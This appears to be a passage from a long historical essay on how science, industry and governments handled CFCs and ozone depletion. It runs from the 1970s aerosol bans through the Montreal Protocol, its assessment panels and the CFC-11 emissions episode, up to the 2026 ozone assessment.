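In the first step, chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO), leaving ordinary oxygen. In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine, which can then react with another ozone molecule. Because the chlorine is not used up, a little of it can destroy a lot of ozone. Cicerone, in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, used the example of a chain that repeats 10,000 times, in which a gas present at a few parts per billion could control the amount of another that is thousands of times more common.

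Chlorine sometimes leaves this chain by taking a hydrogen atom from methane and becoming hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone. A molecule called hydroxyl can later free the chlorine. To predict ozone loss, chemists therefore had to know how much of the chlorine would be active at any moment, which depended on dozens of other reactions that they had measured poorly or not at all.

Nobody had observed any ozone loss by 1974, and the theory did not predict an observable loss that early. CFCs take years to reach the stratosphere and decades to build up there. Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout* reported an initial rate of loss of about 0.1 per cent a year, while the amount of ozone overhead varies naturally from day to day, with the seasons and with the solar cycle. Other pollution could also hide a loss. Cicerone cited a calculation that aircraft exhaust had created enough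 ozone at lower altitudes between 1970 and 1980 to add 1.5 per cent to the total, which would offset an equal loss in the stratosphere.

A government that waited for a measured loss of ozone before banning CFCs would have waited a long time, and the ban would not have ended the damage, because CFCs already in the air would have kept rising into the stratosphere. Molina and Rowland warned in their first paper that any effect would probably intensify for some time after it appeared, and that recovery could take as long as the molecules last.

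### Spray cans first

An American federal task force reviewed the theory within a year and recommended in mid-1975 that agencies start work on restrictions if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed its assessment. The timeline *Additional Dates of Interest* records that in June 1975, before the Academy had reported, Oregon became the first state to ban CFCs in aerosol sprays, and Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest aerosol maker, announced it would stop using them. A month later the Consumer Product Safety Commission turned down an environmental group's demand for action because it thought the evidence insufficient.

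The Academy published two reports in September 1976, which Physics Today's *Academy delays decision on fluorocarbon regulation* summarised. A panel of atmospheric chemists under Herbert Gutowsky calculated that releases at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone, with a likely range of 2 to 20 per cent. A separate committee under the statistician John Tukey, which advised the government on policy, suggested waiting up to two years for better data and then restricting some uses if a loss of more than a few per cent still looked like a major possibility.

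The CFC industry had already wanted a two-year delay. Tukey's committee set two years as the maximum and wanted rules sooner if the science became clearer before then. Eight days after the Academy's reports came out, the federal task force met, decided that they confirmed its preliminary findings, and unanimously advised agencies to begin rule-making at once. The committee and the task force accepted the same science but disagreed about whether it was good enough to begin making rules.

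The Food and Drug Administration and the EPA proposed a phase-out in October 1976, and the ban on CFCs as aerosol propellants followed in 1978. It exempted essential uses and did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners or foam, which kept its cost low. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, points out that companies could already sell roll-on deodorants, pump sprays and cans that used butane, and that many customers had begun to prefer them. Regulators could conclude that CFCs were unnecessary in hairspray without knowing whether the eventual ozone loss would be 2 per cent or 20.

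The same theory caused less alarm in Britain. The Department of the Environment reviewed the evidence in 1976, and the government continued to wait. Hans Kornberg, who chaired the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, said there was "certainly no need for panic". He compared the worst likely increase in ultraviolet radiation over ten years to moving from the north of Scotland to the south of England. James Lovelock, the British scientist who had first detected CFCs in the atmosphere, doubted in 1978 whether anyone could be sure the published measurements of atmospheric gases were right.

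In March 1980 the European Community adopted a weaker rule than the American one. Member states had to cut their use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in aerosols by at least 30 per cent from its 1976 level, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1982)307* (1982) gives the end of 1981 as the deadline. The Community also told producers not to expand their capacity to make the two gases, but any factory running below capacity could still make more.

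European officials knew of the American estimates of ozone loss. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1980)339* (1980) summarised a review by the Belgian scientist Guy Brasseur, which reported that researchers working with NASA expected an eventual loss of 15 to 18 per cent. Governments with the same studies still acted at different times, so policy did not follow from the science alone.

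A supporter of the linear model could answer that the Europeans had read the studies but did not accept them. *International Regime Formation*, Rowlands's thesis on ozone and climate negotiations, gives this some support. Most atmospheric research took place in the United States, and governments tended to trust their own scientists. At talks in Munich in December 1978, British and French representatives referred to unpublished "new developments", which technical experts meeting in Bonn the week before had given little credence. But Britain and France also had large CFC producers, so it is hard to tell whether their governments doubted the science or found it convenient to say they did.

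### Four estimates in eight years

The Academy revised its estimate three times after 1976. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported the second figure, and Rowlands gives the last two:

| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% (range 2–20%) |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

"Eventual" means the loss once CFCs break down in the atmosphere as fast as factories release them. Reaching that balance would take more than a century if emissions stayed constant. The 1976 panel expected half of the loss within about 50 years, and the 1979 panel within 30.

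The estimates changed because chemists kept finding new reactions and remeasuring old ones. Shortly before the 1976 report, Rowland, Molina and a colleague discovered that chlorine nitrate, a compound that ties up chlorine monoxide, was more stable in ultraviolet light than chemists had expected. Including it reduced the predicted ozone loss by a factor of about 1.85, so without it the Academy's 7 per cent would have been about 13. In the late 1970s new measurements showed that a reaction that produces hydroxyl was faster than the models had assumed. The additional hydroxyl meant more active chlorine, which raised the estimate.

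After 1979, chemists found that several reactions that remove hydroxyl were also faster than they had thought, and the estimate fell again. In October 1981 the CFC industry submitted a paper to UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, noting that the new chemistry had cut the calculated loss from about 10 per cent to about 6 in a single year. According to *The Hole Story* (Reason, 1992), a magazine article critical of the regulation, the Academy thought by 1984 that total ozone might even increase. Cicerone had explained that as ozone thinned in the upper stratosphere and other gases accumulated, more ozone might form below about 25 kilometres, leaving the total almost unchanged.

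Experts became surer that CFCs destroy ozone while repeatedly revising their estimates of how much. Cicerone wrote that field measurements had supported every element of Molina and Rowland's hypothesis, and that there was "no serious doubt at all" that chlorine would strongly attack ozone at around 40 kilometres. Every later estimate in the table fell within the Academy's 1976 range of 2 to 20 per cent, so the first panel had judged its uncertainty well, at least for the chemistry it knew about. It had warned that the range made no allowance for important reactions that nobody had yet recognised.

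Regulation led to some of this research. When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in August 1977, it required the EPA and other agencies to study the ozone layer and report back every two years. The National Research Council produced *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982) because the EPA needed material for one of these reports. The evidence gathered under this requirement made the hazard look smaller.

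The American aerosol ban stayed in place as the estimates fell. Manufacturers had already switched to other propellants, so there was probably little demand to switch back. But the lower estimates helped prevent further rules, and the EPA's planned second phase, which would have covered the remaining uses of CFCs, stalled. Anne Gorsuch, who took over the agency under President Reagan, called the ozone theory "highly controversial" and said more data seemed necessary. Lovelock wrote in 1984 that politicians would probably not have legislated in the 1970s if they had known what chemists had since learned.

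Robert Watson, a chemist who managed ozone research at NASA, gave Grundmann a fuller explanation in 1995, which Grundmann later published as *Interview with Dr. Robert Watson*. He said the new administration cared less about the environment and the EPA was divided. CFC emissions had levelled off because of a recession, but people thought the market had matured. Companies saw low estimates and no political will, so they stopped looking for substitutes. Watson thought this might have caused a decade's delay.

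### One assessment in place of six

Watson counted at least six or seven assessments of the ozone layer in about two years around 1980. The European Community, NASA, the Academy, UNEP, the British government and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) had each written one. The assessments agreed on much, but industry and others focused on the differences. Negotiators could favor the national report that suited their government.

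Watson set out to replace them with a single international document. Early on, he learned that Adrian Tuck, a scientist then working for the British government, could not take part in a NASA programme but could if the WMO ran it. The WMO and NASA produced a joint report in 1981, and a much larger project began in 1984.

*Atmospheric Ozone 1985* had seven sponsors, including the WMO, UNEP, the European Commission and the West German research ministry. Benedick, the former chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that about 150 scientists of various nationalities worked on it for more than a year. Their report filled three volumes and nearly 1,100 pages. The sponsors could suggest participants, but according to Watson they had no say over who wrote or reviewed the text, and could not censor it.

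The merging happened mainly in meetings. Scientists whose models gave different results had to examine the same data together, and Watson recalled that some of their differences "almost seemed to disappear". Others remained, such as how the loss would vary with latitude and season. The report described these differences. It also stated that in every model, adding chlorine and bromine reduced ozone at high altitude. Watson did not think scientists had to reach a single position, and he wanted the report to include any minority views.

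Watson also avoided saying in public whether governments should regulate CFCs, since he thought nobody would trust an assessment whose chairman had taken a side. When Senator John Chafee asked him directly at a hearing, he said he favoured a worldwide freeze and a cut of about 20 per cent. He later acknowledged that this was partly a political judgement.

Watson was describing his own success, and the project was less neutral in one respect than he suggests. Benedick says that American scientists led it, at a time when the American government was pressing for controls. Still, the process dealt with the complaint that had weakened earlier reports. European governments could hardly dismiss this one as an American document when their own scientists had helped write it and their own institutions had helped pay for it.

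The 1985 assessment's chapter *Model Predictions* still identified CFC-11 and CFC-12 as the main threats to the ozone layer. The outlook had changed because the Academy's low figures assumed constant emissions, but emissions had begun to climb again after the recession. At 3 per cent growth a year, they would double in under 24 years and be almost eight times as large after 70. In the assessment's models, total ozone changed little if CFC emissions stayed near their level at the time while other gases increased, but fell substantially if CFC emissions kept growing at a few per cent a year.

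*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) cites projections in which emissions growing at 2.5 per cent a year did 90 per cent more damage to public health than emissions growing at 1.2 per cent. Much of the disagreement about the size of the harm was therefore about future sales of CFCs, on which atmospheric chemists had no special knowledge and which policy could change directly.

### The Antarctic surprise

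Governments first tried to agree on controls before the assessment was finished. The United States proposed a worldwide ban on CFC aerosols, which the European Community opposed. Brasseur and a colleague had just concluded that the threat was "distant" and there was time for more research, which strengthened the Community's case. Japan and the Soviet Union also wanted proof of cause and effect. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore committed its signatories to research and cooperation, but not to binding cuts. A separate resolution acknowledged a "possibility" that CFC emissions could modify the ozone layer.

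Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had been falling sharply each southern spring. Benedick puts the drop at about 40 per cent compared with the 1960s. The group had hesitated to publish such an extraordinary result. American satellites had been passing overhead since 1979, but their software had set aside readings far below the expected range. When NASA researchers rechecked the data, they found the same seasonal hole and showed that it was roughly as large as Antarctica.

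The Antarctic ozone loss was the first large loss anyone had measured, and no model had predicted it. It suggested that the models lacked something important, which made it worrying in a way that a forecast loss of 2 to 4 per cent was not. Benedick later pointed out that chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect before the ozone collapsed. Nobody could have foreseen the collapse from a steady trend in the data.

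Scientists disagreed about what was causing the ozone hole. Some blamed chlorine, others thought that changing winds were moving ozone-poor air into the region, and a third group suspected the solar cycle. An American expedition in 1986 largely ruled out the solar explanation, but the other two groups were still arguing when negotiators met in 1987. Later measurements showed that chlorine was responsible.

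Watson advised the American government to decide what it wanted from a treaty as if there were no ozone hole. He reasoned that if governments justified a treaty by blaming the hole on CFCs, and the hole turned out to be natural, the case for the treaty would collapse. He also believed that the worldwide threat to ozone was serious enough to justify controls whatever had caused the hole. Benedick agrees that most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the talks.

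Although the official argument left out the ozone hole, people still had it in mind. Watson showed the satellite images to European politicians, while telling them that nobody had proved a human cause. He said the hole was "irrelevant on paper" to the American position, but his personal deduction was that it had mattered a great deal to the Europeans. Rowlands also thinks the images conveyed the seriousness of the problem. Neither can show that the images changed any government's vote.

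### The treaty of September 1987

Negotiations on binding cuts began in late 1986, with the European Community as the main opponent. Benedick says the Community relied heavily on data from a few companies, whose executives sometimes sat on official delegations. His team once came across a Community negotiating instruction typed on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. *Effect of CFCs on the Atmosphere* (1985), a paper by the manufacturers' joint research programme that appears under UNEP's name, had contrasted ozone changes that were "actually occurring" with "hypothetical or calculated" ones. Robert Kehoe had used much the same distinction to defend leaded petrol in 1925.

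In April 1987 UNEP brought modellers together in Würzburg, West Germany, to compare what their models predicted under different control strategies. This was more useful to negotiators than discussing whether the ozone hole was man-made, because it gave them estimates of what each proposed cut would achieve. Rowlands reports growing agreement after the meeting that continued emissions could cause significant ozone losses.

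The Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted in September 1987, covered eight chemicals: five CFCs and three halons, which are related compounds that contain bromine and that people used in fire extinguishers. For industrialised countries it set these limits on consumption:

| Chemicals | Limit compared with 1986 | Starting |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | No increase | Mid-1989 |
| CFCs | 20% cut | Mid-1993 |
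| CFCs | 50% cut | Mid-1998 |
| Halons | No increase | 1992 |

The Montreal Protocol allowed developing countries with low CFC consumption to delay its controls for ten years. It also required regular expert reviews so that governments could change the limits as the evidence changed.

Benedick told the Senate that these cuts imposed real costs to prevent theoretical dangers. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in industrialised countries live. Models predicted no worldwide loss for at least another twenty years at existing emission levels. The available measurements of ultraviolet radiation at the ground showed a decrease.

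### What the experts had agreed on

In *Ozone and climate*, Grundmann (2006) concludes from this history that governments can adopt ambitious rules without a scientific consensus. In his later article, he adds that the most important report on long-term ozone loss came out in 1988, a year after the treaty. He gives more weight to cheap substitutes, pressure from leading countries and public expectation of action.

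Haas attributes more to experts. He describes an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in several countries who gathered information, passed it to governments and companies, and helped write policy. He considers their greatest success to be influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer. Edward Parson, in his 2003 history of the negotiations, *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, emphasises authoritative assessment. He argues that the 1985 report mattered because it established a few claims that participants could no longer credibly deny.

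Rowlands makes the strongest claim for scientific consensus, which he treats as necessary for an international regime. Yet he dates that consensus to March 1988, six months after governments adopted the Protocol. This is less of a problem for his argument because he is explaining the regime as it stood in 1991, after governments had tightened it. But if the 1987 treaty counts as a success in its own right, either consensus was not necessary for it or Rowlands has dated the wrong consensus.

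The second possibility looks more promising once the claims are separated. By September 1987, expert opinion on the five questions stood roughly as follows:

| Question | State of agreement |
|---|---|
| Can it cause harm? | Broad agreement that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, and that less ozone means more ultraviolet |
| Is exposure or change occurring? | Agreement that CFCs were accumulating and that ozone had fallen over Antarctica, but not that it had fallen worldwide |
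| Is harm occurring because of it? | No agreement |
| How large is the harm? | Agreement that continued growth in CFCs could bring significant losses, but not on the amount |
| Would a given control reduce it at acceptable cost? | Agreement that lower emissions would mean less chlorine, but a sharp dispute over cost |

Rowlands's date of March 1988 belongs to the third row because it marks when most experts came to accept that CFCs were already destroying ozone. Grundmann is right that the treaty came before this. Parson's argument concerns the first row and part of the fourth, on which the 1985 assessment had recorded substantial agreement. Benedick calls scientific consensus "essential" and also says that the negotiators acted on unproven theories, which can both be true if they refer to different rows.

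Some disagreement remains after this sorting. Rowlands reads the 1985 assessment as evidence of a consensus that damage had already occurred, while Benedick, who cites the same assessment, says that nobody had demonstrated a loss outside Antarctica. Haas and Grundmann also differ about causes. Haas's account requires that experts changed what governments did, but it does not require a worldwide consensus, because a small, well-placed group of experts can persuade a government even while most of their colleagues are undecided.

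Scientific agreement that CFCs can destroy ozone does not by itself explain the treaty, because it already existed in 1982, when the EPA's second phase of regulation was making no progress. Between 1985 and 1987, the joint assessment appeared, the ozone hole became famous and emissions grew. Chafee introduced bills on CFCs in the Senate, and Benedick told him in May 1987 that they were helping the negotiations. Haas also mentions a change in the small committee that first drafted the European Community's positions. It consisted of the past, present and next chairs of the environment ministers' council, and it could support stricter controls once Britain's turn had ended. Because these changes happened within about two years, it is not clear from the record whether the treaty would have failed without any one of them.

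The American aerosol ban also influenced the outcome, for commercial rather than scientific reasons. American producers lost much of their home market while their European competitors kept theirs, and the Americans complained to Washington that this was unfair. Grundmann thinks that wanting a level playing field may explain why American producers began to reconsider their opposition to international controls in 1986, when European producers were still citing scientific uncertainty.

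## CFCs after the treaty: new evidence, industry and the assessment panels

On 16 September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve CFC consumption without knowing what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The same day, NASA's ER-2 research aircraft flew south from Chile into the hole and collected some of the strongest evidence that chlorine was responsible.

### Flights into the ozone hole

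The aircraft flew from Punta Arenas, near the southern tip of South America. Zurer, in *Complex Mission Set To Probe Origins of Antarctic Ozone Hole*, reported that 160 scientists, engineers and technicians had taken almost all of the city's 108 hotel rooms. The leaders included Robert Watson and Adrian Tuck, who had worked to replace rival national ozone assessments with a joint one. *Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment*, a retrospective by NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, lists the Chemical Manufacturers Association among the funders, alongside government agencies, universities and foreign weather services, so the industry was helping to pay for research that might implicate its own product.

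Researchers needed the flights to distinguish between the two remaining explanations of the hole, chlorine and a change in the winds that lifted ozone-poor air into the region from below. They had already found that ozone over Antarctica varied with temperature, but this did not show which explanation was right, because temperature might be either a cause or an effect of the ozone loss.

The 1974 theory could not explain the hole by itself. It relied on free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower stratosphere, and most of the chlorine there should have been locked up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. NOAA's *Science Introduction*, an excerpt from the mission plan, describes a possible answer. Clouds form in the polar stratosphere in winter, and reactions on their surfaces could release the chlorine. When sunlight returned in spring, chlorine monoxide could then destroy ozone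 without any free oxygen atoms:

1. ClO + ClO → (ClO)₂
2. (ClO)₂ + sunlight → 2Cl + O₂
3. 2Cl + 2O₃ → 2ClO + 2O₂

The cycle turns two ozone molecules into three molecules of ordinary oxygen and re-forms the chlorine monoxide, which can then repeat the process. Because the first step needs two molecules of chlorine monoxide to meet, doubling the amount makes that step about four times as fast. This helps to explain why ozone could collapse after chlorine had risen for years with little visible effect.

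The plan also covered three other chains of reactions, including one involving bromine. All four produced chlorine monoxide, so measuring that gas was a priority. The researchers also measured nitrous oxide, which comes from the ground and breaks down high in the stratosphere, so air that had recently risen would contain much more of it than air that had sunk from above.

In *Ozone destruction by chlorine radicals within the Antarctic vortex*, Anderson, Brune and Proffitt (1989) tracked chlorine monoxide and ozone over ten ER-2 flights between 23 August and 22 September. On the first flight, chlorine monoxide increased sharply south of 65 degrees, but ozone stayed level. By 16 September, ozone was low where chlorine monoxide was high, which NOAA's *Research Overview* calls some of the most compelling evidence from the mission. The chlorine monoxide was there before the ozone disappeared from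 the same region, which happened once the sun had risen.

Nitrous oxide was low inside the hole, which meant that the air had been sinking. This was evidence against the rising-air theory. Winds still mattered, because they isolate the cold air in which the clouds form, but the flights settled the main dispute about Antarctica. They could not show whether ozone was also declining where most people live.

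### The Ozone Trends Panel

In October 1986, NASA had set up a panel to answer that question with NOAA, UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization and the Federal Aviation Administration. Watson chaired it, and more than 100 scientists took part. Satellite readings seemed to show a rapid worldwide loss of ozone, but many scientists suspected that the instruments were faulty.

The satellite instruments compared sunlight scattered back by the atmosphere with sunlight reflected from a plate on the spacecraft. The plate gradually darkened in orbit, which could look like a change in ozone. Ground stations had longer records, but their instruments also needed recalibrating, and some stations had done this badly. The panel used each set of measurements to check the other. A sudden jump at one station that did not appear in the satellite data probably came from a fault at the station, while a slow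 drift between the satellite and the whole network probably came from a fault on the satellite.

The panel then had to separate any lasting ozone loss from natural variation, including the 11-year solar cycle. Neil Harris, a graduate student of Sherwood Rowland, compared 1965–1975 with 1976–1986, so each period covered about one solar cycle. He also looked at each month separately. Earlier analyses had assumed the same trend all year round, which hid a larger loss in winter.

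On 15 March 1988 the panel announced that ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 per cent between 1969 and 1986. That band includes nearly all of Europe and most of the United States. The winter loss was 2.3 to 6.2 per cent, depending on latitude, which was larger than models had predicted.

The panel was more confident about Antarctica than about the rest of the world. It attributed the hole mainly to man-made chlorine, but said only that CFCs and other gases might explain all or part of the northern loss. It had not measured any increase in skin cancer. By then, however, scientists had observed ozone loss over populated areas, which they had only forecast during the negotiations.

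When governments adopted the Protocol, the panel had already been working for eleven months and the aircraft were already flying, so the Protocol did not produce either set of findings. In this case, agreement that CFCs were destroying ozone followed the rule but did not result from it.

### DuPont's decision

DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had promised in the 1970s to stop making them if reputable evidence showed they endangered health by depleting ozone. In early 1988 three American senators asked it to keep the promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March, writing that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. On 24 March, nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs.

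The timing suggests that the science changed the company's mind. DuPont already knew about the treaty and the possible market for substitutes when Heckert wrote his letter, and the panel's report was the main new information. One of DuPont's own scientists, Mack McFarland, had served on the panel, so managers did not have to rely on outsiders to judge its analysis.

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont came to favour international controls partly because it expected to profit from the replacements. CFCs were cheap and brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues report in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) that an international team of experts working for the EPA in 1987 expected substitutes to cost three to five times as much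 to produce as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. Few customers would pay the higher price while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed regulation to create a market.

Some sceptics claimed that the producers had invented the ozone theory to sell substitutes. This is hard to believe, because the industry had spent more than a decade attacking the theory, and companies had stopped looking for substitutes when regulation seemed unlikely in the early 1980s.

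The scientific and commercial explanations are hard to separate, because measured ozone loss over Europe and North America made stricter rules likely, which reduced the value of CFC factories and increased the value of having substitutes early. But science alone does not explain why companies reacted differently to the same evidence. Andersen and colleagues describe Imperial Chemical Industries, the British producer, as sceptical and obstructive even after the treaty. Commercial interest also helps explain why DuPont chose a gradual phase-out over an immediate stop, since a gradual phase-out gave it time to build new plants.

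Andersen and colleagues estimate that only 15 per cent of the uses of ozone-depleting chemicals moved to other fluorinated gases. For the rest, users switched to different technologies or contained their emissions, or the use disappeared. If DuPont hoped that its customers would switch from one of its gases to another, it was largely disappointed.

### From a 50 per cent cut to a full phase-out

The cuts agreed in 1987 were too small to stop chlorine from building up, because CFCs last so long. Suppose the atmosphere holds 10 million tonnes of a gas that survives for 140 years on average, roughly the lifetime Andersen and colleagues give for CFC-12. About 71,000 tonnes break down each year. Halving emissions from 400,000 tonnes a year would still add 200,000 tonnes annually, nearly three times the amount that breaks down. Emissions would have to fall by about 82 per cent to keep the amount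 in the atmosphere steady.

Article 6 of the Protocol gave governments a way to correct this. It required them to assess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, they had to convene panels of experts, who had a year to report.

Governments could then tighten the treaty in two ways. An adjustment changes the timetable for a chemical that the treaty already covers. It can pass by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, and it binds every party without a new round of ratification. An amendment adds new chemicals and applies only to countries that ratify it. The first two rounds brought the following changes:

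| Meeting | CFC limit for industrialised countries | Chemicals added |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 | More CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 | HCFCs, hydrobromofluorocarbons, methyl bromide |

HCFCs were substitutes for CFCs and damage ozone less. Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs. In London, governments also agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of the switch in developing countries with low consumption. Birmpili (2018), in *Montreal Protocol at 30*, puts the fund's spending at more than $3.8 billion since 1991.

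Andersen and colleagues count five amendments and six adjustments to the treaty between 1990 and 2016. The last of these amendments, agreed in Kigali in 2016, covers HFCs, which replaced many of the older chemicals. HFCs barely affect ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UNEP office that serves the treaty, countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances by November 2026.

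### The three panels

Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, organised four panels in 1988, and the technology and economics panels merged after their first reports. The three that remain have different jobs:

| Panel | What governments ask it | Who sits on it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Assessment Panel | How are ozone and the gases that affect it changing, and why? | Atmospheric scientists |
| Environmental Effects Assessment Panel | What does more ultraviolet do to health, ecosystems and materials? | Mainly biologists, health researchers and materials scientists |
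| Technology and Economic Assessment Panel | Which uses can stop, how soon and at what cost? | Engineers, chemists, economists and managers from industry, government and universities |

This division separates several questions that disputes over a hazard usually mix together. Engineers assess whether refrigerators can work without CFCs, but not how much ozone has been lost, and atmospheric chemists can assess the ozone loss without estimating what a new refrigerator would cost.

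Governments decide what the panels study, but they do not approve the scientific findings line by line, as they do with the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Andersen and colleagues say that Tolba insisted on qualified experts and on publication without political censorship. Governments do influence the panels in other ways. At their meeting in November 2026, they reorganised one of the technology panel's committees and told two others to report only every two years, unless governments need more frequent reports.

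Authors delivered rough drafts of the 2026 scientific assessment in April 2025, and outside experts reviewed later drafts that autumn and again in April 2026. According to NOAA, journal papers had to be accepted for publication by 1 June to be cited. A panel meeting in Geneva then reviewed the executive summary from 20 to 24 July. WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026) explains that the panel's chairs can also bring urgent scientific issues to governments between assessments.

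The panels are supposed to inform decisions without making them. Ashley Woodcock, speaking for the technology panel in July 2026, told governments that its advice was "always policy-neutral", according to the Ozone Secretariat. He added that regulatory decisions, and delays in making them, could affect which alternatives were available.

### Why engineers from user industries mattered

CFC producers knew the cost of making refrigerants and solvents, but they knew less about whether a circuit board needed cleaning with CFC-113 and had little reason to ask. The companies that bought CFCs could answer such questions, and many wanted to stop depending on chemicals that would soon be scarce.

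Halons, the bromine compounds in fire extinguishers, are a good example. Testing and training accounted for 90 per cent of emissions, though an outsider might assume that most came from putting out fires. Thomas Morehouse and Gary Taylor chaired the technology panel's halon committee. Morehouse was responsible for ending the US Air Force's use of halons, and Taylor also chaired a committee that set fire-protection standards. They organised the research and demonstrations needed to stop using halons in tests and drills.

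Electronics engineers on the solvents committee also showed that water sprinklers could safely protect most electronic equipment. A company worried about losing data could keep copies elsewhere. Governments ended halon production in industrialised countries in 1994, two years earlier than for any other ozone-depleting chemical.

Electronics companies found similar savings. The telecommunications company AT&T announced a water-based cleaning process that worked as well as CFC-113. Other companies, drawing partly on the work of Brazilian engineers at a Ford plant, developed solder that left so little residue that circuit boards did not need cleaning. In these cases the best replacement for a CFC was a different process, which a list of possible chemical substitutes would not have included.

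The treaty helped produce this knowledge. Birmpili recalls that in the 1980s, people thought the alternatives to CFCs, where any existed, were too costly or unfeasible. Once companies knew CFC supplies would shrink, they had a reason to test the alternatives, and the tests showed which cuts were affordable. Regulation therefore did more to settle the argument about cost than the one about whether CFCs destroyed ozone.

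#### Conflicts of interest

Industry engineers have a conflict of interest. A company that has invested in a new solvent gains if governments ban the old one, and a company that has not invested may exaggerate how hard it is to switch. IARC would let people with such conflicts join a discussion about cancer but not the evaluation.

For the technology panel, Tolba favoured experts from organisations that had pledged to phase out the chemicals or were trying to, rather than neutral people. Stephen Andersen and Victor Buxton, the first chairs, persuaded him to let them recruit members themselves instead of relying on nominations. They also left out the companies that made ozone-depleting substances, although later assessments included them. Andersen, who worked for the EPA, had already recruited sympathetic companies to the agency's 1987 team, and he writes that such experts could "out-gun and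 outmaneuver the opposition". Choosing members this way was good for finding solutions, but it probably made the panel more optimistic than a random selection of engineers would have been.

There are still good reasons to trust its main findings. Other people can check whether a cleaning process works by cleaning something with it. Andersen and colleagues describe how an independent testing laboratory checked equipment for recycling car refrigerant before car manufacturers accepted it under their warranties. A user company may also suffer the consequences if it recommends a bad substitute. Robert Kehoe, by contrast, worked for the seller of leaded petrol and controlled most of the evidence about its effects on the public.

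The same argument does not apply to judgements that nobody can test quickly, such as the long-term side effects of a substitute. It also carries little weight when every member with relevant knowledge works for companies with the same interest. Andersen and his co-authors helped to run the ozone institutions, so their praise of the panels deserves some caution. But evidence from the phase-out supports their central claim that industry could phase out these chemicals much faster than it had said.

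### Monitoring after the phase-out

By 2010 the Protocol had banned almost all production of CFC-11, and countries had reported production close to zero since 2006. The gas's concentration in the atmosphere should have fallen steadily while the remaining stock leaked out of old foam and refrigerators. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half since 2012.

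The researchers inferred emissions of CFC-11 from its concentration in the air. They knew roughly how quickly the gas breaks down, so a slower decline suggested that emissions had risen. A change in atmospheric circulation could explain part of the slowdown, but the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new source in the north. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent. Readings in Hawaii suggested that the extra gas came from eastern Asia.

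In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace an increase in CFC-11 emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. China stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their level before the increase.

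Exposing the problem took both the production reports that countries filed and measurements of the air. Without the reports, scientists would have had less reason to think the emissions were illegal, and without the measurements the reports would have looked correct. The reporting requirement produced evidence, but it depended on monitoring that governments could not influence through their reports.

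That monitoring is still incomplete. Scientists could trace much of the CFC-11 to its source because two stations happened to be downwind of eastern China, but many other industrial regions have no stations nearby. At the November 2026 meeting, governments discussed new stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on how to operate them. They also considered an unexplained gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, and the larger emissions that scientists infer from atmospheric measurements. They encouraged countries to share data voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for more analysis.

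### The latest assessment

NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* gives the executive summary of the 2026 assessment, and the full report is due at the end of the year. The full report will also cover the possible effects on ozone of stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere.

The last complete assessment, published in 2022, projected that if current policies remained in place, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere had fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared.

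The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about this trend. The 2025 hole was small, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes its size to unusually strong polar winds and says it would have been even larger without the international controls.

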